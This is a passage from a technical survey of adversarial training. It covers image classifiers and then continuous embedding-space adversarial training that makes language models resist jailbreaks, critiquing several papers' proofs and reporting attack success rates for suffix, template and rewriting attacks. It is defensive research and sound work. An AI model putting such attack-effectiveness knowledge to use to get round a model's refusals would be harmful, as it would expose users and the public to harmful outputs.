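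The gains from fine-tuning are uncertain because the networks were trained against the same kind of attack that was later used to measure their accuracy. The largest gain, 9.7 points, is also less than half the 21.5-point gap between the two average-budget attacks in the CIFAR-10 row. Fine-tuning may have made the networks more robust, or it may partly have made this attack less effective. Testing the fine-tuned networks with the nearest-error search would help settle this.

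At equal radius and with the same norm, the robust loss under an average budget is an upper bound on the per-image robust loss, so a network with a small average-budget loss also has a small per-image loss. In the fine-tuning experiments, robustness to per-image attacks rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks trained without extra data and fell by 1.4 to 3 points for the other three. The falls are consistent with this bound because the average-budget loss of those three networks was still far from small. Bai and colleagues attribute the falls to fine-tuning on the original images alone after training on much larger data sets. They suggest training from scratch on a sum of both robust losses, but leave this to future work because of the computation it would need.

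Robust cross-entropy is also an unreliable way to choose between networks. Le and colleagues prove that, at every positive radius and for both per-image and average budgets, a network with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower robust cross-entropy than one with perfect robust accuracy. This can happen because a wrong prediction can have a lower cross-entropy than a correct one, as in the four-class example in the first section, and a network could make such wrong predictions on every possible image. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under their attacks had the higher error under those attacks.

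## Language models perturbed in their embeddings

An adversary can change an image slightly because an image is an array of numbers. A prompt to a language model is text, which the model splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then looks up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix, and all later steps work with vectors. Someone who types a prompt can use only the vectors in the matrix, while an adversary with access to the model's internals could move each vector by any small amount.

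The usual threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. Finding the worst such prompt is a combinatorial problem, since an adversary who may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about $10^{90}$ choices. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report that an established search over tokens needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to attack one training example, while a search over embeddings needs 10 of each. One training step took 1,568 seconds with the token search and 3.2 seconds with the embedding search.

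### The budget and the training objective

In continuous adversarial training, the adversary perturbs the embedded prompt $E$, which has one column per token. It adds a matrix $\Delta$ whose columns each have Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$. This is a whole-matrix budget, $\|\Delta\|_{1\to2}\le\varepsilon$, of the kind that led to the Lasso in regression. The problem splits into a separate maximisation for each prompt, but these can't be split further by token because the model combines all the tokens.

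Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the prompt and $r$ a refusal. The learner solves

$$\min_\theta\ -\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(r\mid E+\Delta^*)-\log p_\theta(h\mid E+\Delta^*)\big]-\mathbb E\log p_\theta(a\mid x),$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the perturbation within the budget that makes $h$ most probable. The first expectation is the safety term. The second is the utility term, which rewards good answers $a$ to ordinary prompts $x$ and keeps the model from refusing everything.

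The adversary only makes the harmful answer more likely, while the learner's safety term also depends on the refusal, so this is not quite a min-max problem. As for images, the learner searches for $\Delta^*$ with a few steps of projected gradient ascent. For both reasons, the safety loss in training is a lower bound on its worst case within the budget.

It's also unclear how this budget relates to text. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart, so a radius of 5% would have to be 28 times larger to reach from one to the other. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) note in *MixAT* that most perturbed embeddings match no text. The training adversary can therefore reach embeddings that no typed prompt produces, but it can't reach all the ones that typed prompts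 do, so a small training loss gives no guarantee against real jailbreaks.

### Regression inside a prompt

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, try to explain why the method works anyway. Like Kumano, they use a simplified linear transformer, but they prompt it with linear regression tasks instead of classification tasks. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $x_i$ with answers $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ and a query $x_q$. The coefficients $w$ are new in every prompt, and the model must predict $y_q=w\cdot x_q$. The features have covariance $\Lambda$, and the entries of $w$ are independent with variance 1.

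The model has one layer of linear self-attention, which compares the query with each example through inner products. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix $W$ in front of it. They start two other blocks of weights at zero and prove that these stay at zero in the training they analyse. The prediction is then

$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_i y_i\,(Wx_i)^\top K\,Wx_q ,$$

where $K$ collects the remaining attention weights. The training adversary moves each embedded example $Wx_i$ by a vector $\delta_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ but leaves the answers and the query alone. The min-max problem is

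$$\min_{W,K}\ \mathbb E\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \tfrac12\Big(\frac1N\sum_i y_i(Wx_i+\delta_i)^\top KWx_q-y_q\Big)^2 .$$

With those two blocks at zero, the inner maximisation is easy because the prediction is linear in the perturbations. Writing $u=KWx_q$, the adversary points every $\delta_i$ along $u$ or against it, and the worst loss is

$$\tfrac12\Big(|\hat y-y_q|+\varepsilon\|u\|_2\cdot\frac1N\sum_i|y_i|\Big)^2 .$$

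The learner's part is harder because it requires averaging this expression over random prompts and then minimising the average. Fu and Wang replace the expression with an upper bound in two steps.

1. They separate the clean error from the adversary's shift with the inequality $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$, which removes the cross term. (Their constant is twice as large because it allows for terms that later vanish, but this does not change the minimiser.)
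2. They apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the shift, which replaces the mean absolute answer with the root-mean-square answer. This step would be exact for an average budget over the examples in the prompt.

The surrogate is then

$$2\,\mathbb E(\hat y-y_q)^2+2\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\,\mathbb E\|KWx_q\|_2^2 ,$$

a squared error plus a ridge-like penalty. For a fixed invertible $W$, its minimiser satisfies

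$$W^\top KW=W^\top\big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2I\big)^{-1}W\Lambda,\qquad \Gamma=\tfrac{N+1}N\Lambda+\tfrac1N\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)I .$$

With $d$ uncorrelated features of variance 1 and a long prompt, the model shrinks its prediction along each singular direction of $W$ by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+d\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value.

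### Shrinkage helps only against strong attacks

Fu and Wang evaluate the trained model with a different attack, meant to resemble text added to the end of a prompt. The adversary perturbs the original features, instead of the embeddings, of each of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$. For long prompts, the attack's strength depends only on $\rho M/N$.

The table gives the expected loss for two uncorrelated features of variance 1, with $W$ fixed at the identity.

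| Training radius $\varepsilon$ | Shrinkage factor | No attack | $\rho M/N=0.5$ | $\rho M/N=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 5.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 3.28 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 1.91 |
| very large | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training with perturbed embeddings reduces the damage from the strong attack but makes the model worse under the weak one. Shrinking the prediction helps only when $\rho M/N$ exceeds about 0.80. Below that, the best prediction is the same as it would be without an adversary, just as the robust regression solutions fitted the data exactly at small budgets.

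The fourth column also shows how much the surrogate changes the solution. When $W$ is the identity, the training adversary with radius 0.5 is as strong as the attack in that column, so the exact min-max solution would keep the factor at 1 and have a robust loss of 0.32. The surrogate's solution reduces the factor by a third and has a robust loss of 0.48.

Another problem arises when the learner may also choose $W$, as Fu and Wang intend. If the learner multiplies $W$ by 10 and divides $K$ by 100, the clean predictions stay the same, but the adversary's shift becomes ten times smaller because the embeddings grow while the budget stays fixed. The learner can repeat this forever, so neither the exact problem nor the surrogate has a minimiser. The proof does not account for this because it treats a term that depends on $W$ as a constant. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text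 Classification* (2016) had already pointed out that a model could make bounded perturbations insignificant by learning very large embeddings, and it normalises the embeddings to prevent this.

### The robust generalisation bound

For a model that satisfies the formula above, Fu and Wang bound the expected loss under the test attack by

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

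where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. The bound falls as the training radius grows, which they take as the explanation for the success of continuous adversarial training. It requires the embedding to have no more dimensions than the input, and the proof replaces an equality with an upper bound at several points.

1. It separates the clean error from the attack, as before.
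2. It expands the clean squared error into $\mathbb E\hat y^2-2\,\mathbb E[\hat yy_q]+\mathbb Ey_q^2$ and drops the middle term, which is never positive.
3. It bounds the attack with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.
4. It replaces the feature covariance with its extreme eigenvalues, and all the singular values in the denominator with the smallest one.
5. It drops the cross term when squaring the denominator.

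Step 2 loses the most because it drops the term that measures how well the prediction agrees with the answer. Without that term, a prediction can only increase the bound, so the model that minimizes it always predicts zero. The final $O(1)$ stands for $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$, but always predicting zero has a loss of only $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/2$ under any attack. The bound therefore can't show that a trained model is better than one that ignores its prompt.

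Step 3 of the proof loses a factor of $M$ in the attack term, which should be $M^2\rho^2/N^2$. With the printed term, an attack on a whole long prompt would become harmless, but in the table it keeps its full strength. Once this is corrected and all constants are included, the bound for the model trained at radius 0.5 and attacked at $\rho M/N=0.5$ is 3.33, while the true value is 0.48.

Embedding perturbations have a simpler justification. A shift of length $\rho$ in the input moves the embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$. If $\varepsilon\ge\sigma_{\max}\rho$, the training adversary can reproduce every attack on the input, so the robust training loss is an upper bound on the loss under attack. This holds for any model with a linear embedding, whatever its later layers, provided that the learner solves the inner maximisation exactly.

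### A penalty on the spread of singular values

The bound suggests that the singular values of the embedding matrix should be neither very large nor very small, because large ones increase the numerator and a small one reduces the denominator. In the simpler argument, a training radius of $\varepsilon$ protects against input shifts of up to $\varepsilon/\sigma_i$ along a direction with singular value $\sigma_i$. With a radius of 0.5 and singular values of 5 and 0.1, the model is protected against shifts of up to 0.1 in the first direction and 5 in the second, so it has too little protection in the first and loses useful information in the second.

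Fu and Wang therefore add the following penalty to the training objective, with a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2=\|W\|_F^2-\frac{\|W\|_{\mathrm{nuc}}^2}{d},$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value. They call this the variance, although it is $d$ times the variance. For the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ it equals $50-80/2=10$. Spectral penalties on network layers push down only the largest singular value, whereas this penalty pulls all of them towards their mean.

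The penalty follows only loosely from the bound. For singular values 3 and 1 and a radius of 1, the fraction in the bound is 41 without an attack. Setting both values to their mean of 2 lowers it to 1.9, but dividing the original values by ten lowers it to 0.008. So the bound favours a small embedding matrix even more than one with equal singular values, and the penalty doesn't directly control the matrix's size. Equal singular values are ideal by symmetry when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. With unequal variances, equal singular values no longer shrink every direction equally.

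### Six models and six attacks

Fu and Wang tested the penalty on six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each for 60 steps with a radius of 0.05, using 8 harmful requests and 56 ordinary ones per step. Four of the test attacks add a suffix to the request, one uses a template written by people, and one has another language model rewrite the request. The test set had 100 harmful requests, and each attack prompt got five tries.

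In the table, attack success is the average over the six attacks. Utility is the percentage, corrected for answer length, of ordinary instructions for which a judge model prefers the model's answer to an older reference model's. The three numbers are for the original model, continuous adversarial training, and the same training with the penalty.

| Model | Attack success (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
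| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 / 7.6 / 10.9 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 / 4.9 / 5.8 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 / 12.4 / 5.7 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 / 2.1 / 2.5 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 / 12.5 / 9.0 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 / 6.1 / 6.3 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

Continuous adversarial training makes all six models much harder to jailbreak but worsens their ordinary answers. Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty improves this trade-off. The results support this for Llama-2, where attack success halves with a small loss of utility, and for Vicuna and Mistral, where utility nearly doubles while attacks succeed slightly more often. For Qwen2.5, the gain in robustness is about as large as the loss in utility. Gemma gets slightly worse on both measures, and Llama-3.1 loses 16 points of utility without becoming more robust.

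The comparison also changes the weight $\alpha$ on the safety term, which is 0.5 without the penalty and 0.1 with it. A lower weight alone should raise utility and weaken robustness, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral, but it would not explain the better robustness of Llama-2. A run with $\alpha=0.1$ and no penalty would separate the effect of the weight from that of the penalty, but Fu and Wang don't report one.

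Varying $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect on either model tested. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, cancels the change because it rescales gradients. But AdamW rescales the total gradient, so $\beta$ would cancel only where the penalty provides nearly all of it. For Qwen2.5, the success rate of one suffix attack is 15.4% in the main results and 10.4% in this test, although the setting appears to be the same.

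The penalty changed the embedding matrix as intended. The largest singular value fell, the smallest rose, and the spread narrowed, though Fu and Wang say the narrowing may have been too small. The mean changed by less than 2%, so there is no sign that training got around the perturbation budget by enlarging the embeddings. Training took 336 to 988 seconds without the penalty and 9% to 36% longer with it.

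Average success rates also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. For Vicuna with the penalty, rewriting succeeded in 16% of tries, but at least one of the five tries succeeded for 30% of the requests.

### From regression to refusal

Fu and Wang defend their linear model by pointing to its similarities to real ones. Looking up a token is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector, so both models embed their inputs linearly. They also cite earlier work in which linear attention behaves much like ordinary attention. These similarities make it reasonable to use the model to generate ideas, but the attack it assumes is very different from a jailbreak.

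In the regression problem, the attacker moves existing examples by a limited distance, and the right answer stays the same. A jailbreak suffix consists of new tokens that have no clean version. Replacing one token with another moves the one-hot input vector by $\sqrt2$ and moves the embedding by the full distance between two entries of the embedding matrix. The simple containment argument would need a training radius at least that large, far beyond the 5% to 10% used in practice. The regression model's output also changes in proportion to the perturbation, while a language model may switch from refusing to complying after a small change.

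The evidence that training with perturbed embeddings protects against text attacks therefore has to come from experiments. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness, and that a larger perturbation radius increased robustness but reduced utility. They also report a 0.99 correlation between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks. Judging by the p-value of 0.0075, this correlation comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma.

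Training a model with perturbed embeddings can also leave it more useful than training it with attacks found by searching over tokens. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, a Zephyr model trained with suffix attacks answered 30% of a set of simple harmless requests, while the released version trained with perturbed embeddings answered 97.5%.

### What the perturbations miss

The main objection is that a defence has to withstand every kind of attack, not just the average one. Dékány and colleagues count a harmful request as broken if any of their attacks succeeds on it. They compare training with embedding perturbations around the original requests, training on paraphrased requests without perturbations, and a combination that also perturbs the embeddings of paraphrases. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison,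 but with new prompts that a diffusion language model generates to fit a given harmful answer. The table shows the share of requests broken by at least one attack.

| Training | Dékány and colleagues, four models | Hu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbations only | 67.5–92.5% | 88% |
| New prompts only | 70–100% | 88% |
| Both | 7.5–25% | 36% |

In both studies, neither new prompts nor embedding perturbations are enough alone, but combining them works far better. This is probably because a small ball around the embedding of one request doesn't contain other phrasings of the same request. New prompts add balls around other embeddings, and the perturbations protect the neighbourhood of each. Hu and colleagues attribute failure to a training set that covers too little of natural language and an inner maximisation that is too weak.

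Their own result may make their method look somewhat better than it is, because the attack that breaks 88% of requests for the model trained only on embedding perturbations uses the same kind of prompt generator as their training method. None of the other four attacks breaks more than 13%. Dékány and colleagues' result doesn't depend on such a match. Two rewriting attacks that they did not use in training succeeded on 27.5% to 72.5% of requests against models trained only with embedding perturbations, and on at most 7.5% against models trained with the combination. By contrast, the rewriting attack used by Fu and Wang succeeded in at most 15.2% of tries against models trained only with embedding perturbations. The models, judges and attack settings differ, so a success rate in one paper doesn't reliably predict the rate in another.

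Training with the combination need not take longer than training with embedding perturbations alone. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B in 4 hours on two GPUs instead of 6 hours 40 minutes, because they used 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took longer. Adding suffix attacks to a tenth of the training examples lowered the share of broken requests from 15% to 7.5% but raised the estimated cost from about \$11 to \$80.

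Hu and colleagues also set the radius to infinity and limited the adversary only by its number of search steps. In the linear model, an infinite radius would make the learner predict zero for every prompt. The language models did not collapse like this, although Llama-3-8B complied with only 46% of the harmless requests in a test of excessive refusal, down from 66% before training. The number of search steps can evidently limit the adversary in practice, and a theory based on the radius alone doesn't capture this.

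Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the perturbations but also let the adversary reweight the training examples, within a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal weights. The adversary's best choice is to give each example a weight proportional to $e^{L/t}$, where $L$ is its loss and the temperature $t$ depends on the limit. At $t=1$, two examples with losses 1 and 3 get weights of 12% and 88%. On Mistral-7B, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 10% to 5.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version stopped every attack in the test but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.
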